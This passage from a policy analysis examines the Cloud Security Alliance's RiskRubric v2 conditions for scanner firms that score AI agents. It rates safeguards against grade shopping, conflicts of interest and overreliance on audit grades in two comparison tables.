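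The Cloud Security Alliance has gone part of the way with RiskRubric. Catteddu lists five conditions for the outside firms whose scanners will produce scores under version 2:

| Condition | What it helps with | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Use the Alliance's indicators for at least one type of system | Stops each firm from inventing an easier test | How the Alliance will check that firms apply them properly |
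| Keep the raw test records for audit | Exposes adjustments to published scores | Publication of the records, and scans nobody reports |
| State the version of the method | Prevents comparisons between different tests | The version of the agent |
| Disclose when a score is for the firm's own or an affiliate's product | Reveals the most obvious conflict of interest | Products of paying customers |
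| Produce stable scores when repeating a test | Limits random error and repeated attempts | Whether the score is right |

The fifth condition, stability, is easy to overrate because a scanner that gave every agent 85 would meet it. Catteddu asks for stability "within reasonable bounds" but gives no number, and names no penalty for breaking any of the conditions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) also covers governance structures, so there may be further rules. Tarre reports that Tumeryk, one of the scanner firms, has launched a trial version of its own trust score for the new framework.

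Publishing the test records would let outsiders look for problems that the Cloud Security Alliance missed. The Alliance offered downloadable report cards for the first version and promised detailed test logs "in the coming months". If those logs included failed and abandoned scans, they would be more useful than a confidence index that only counts scanners.

### Which failures the safeguards address

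None of these safeguards prevents a law or contract from depending too heavily on a grade. Some could even encourage it, because a grade from an accredited or insured grader looks safer to write into a rule. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems for fields such as health and defence, which would increase demand for audits that are easy to pass as well as for good ones. Published failure rates would help a little, since a regulator or customer could use them to see that a grade had stopped predicting harm.

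The ratings in this table are judgements. Only the safeguards in the first two rows have support from a randomised trial, which tested them together in pollution audits.

| Safeguard | Shopping | Payment bias | Measurement error | Reliance | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, with pay from a common pool | Strong | Strong | None | None | None |
| Unannounced repeat tests | Some | Some | Some | None | None |
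| Accreditation with specific duties | Some | Some | Some | Could worsen it | Could worsen it |
| Strict liability | Some | Some | Some | None | None |
| Conflict-of-interest rules, including AEF-1 | Little | Some | None | None | Little |
| Assurance levels with matching access | None | None | Some | None | Some |
| Flagging or suspending outdated grades | None | None | Some | Could worsen it | Some |
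| An insurer that keeps most of the risk | Little | Some | Some | Could worsen it | None |
| A register of all tests and withdrawn grades | Strong | Some | Some | None | Some |
| Failure rates for each grade | Some | Some | Strong | Some | Strong |
| RiskRubric's scanner conditions | Little | Little | Some | None | None |
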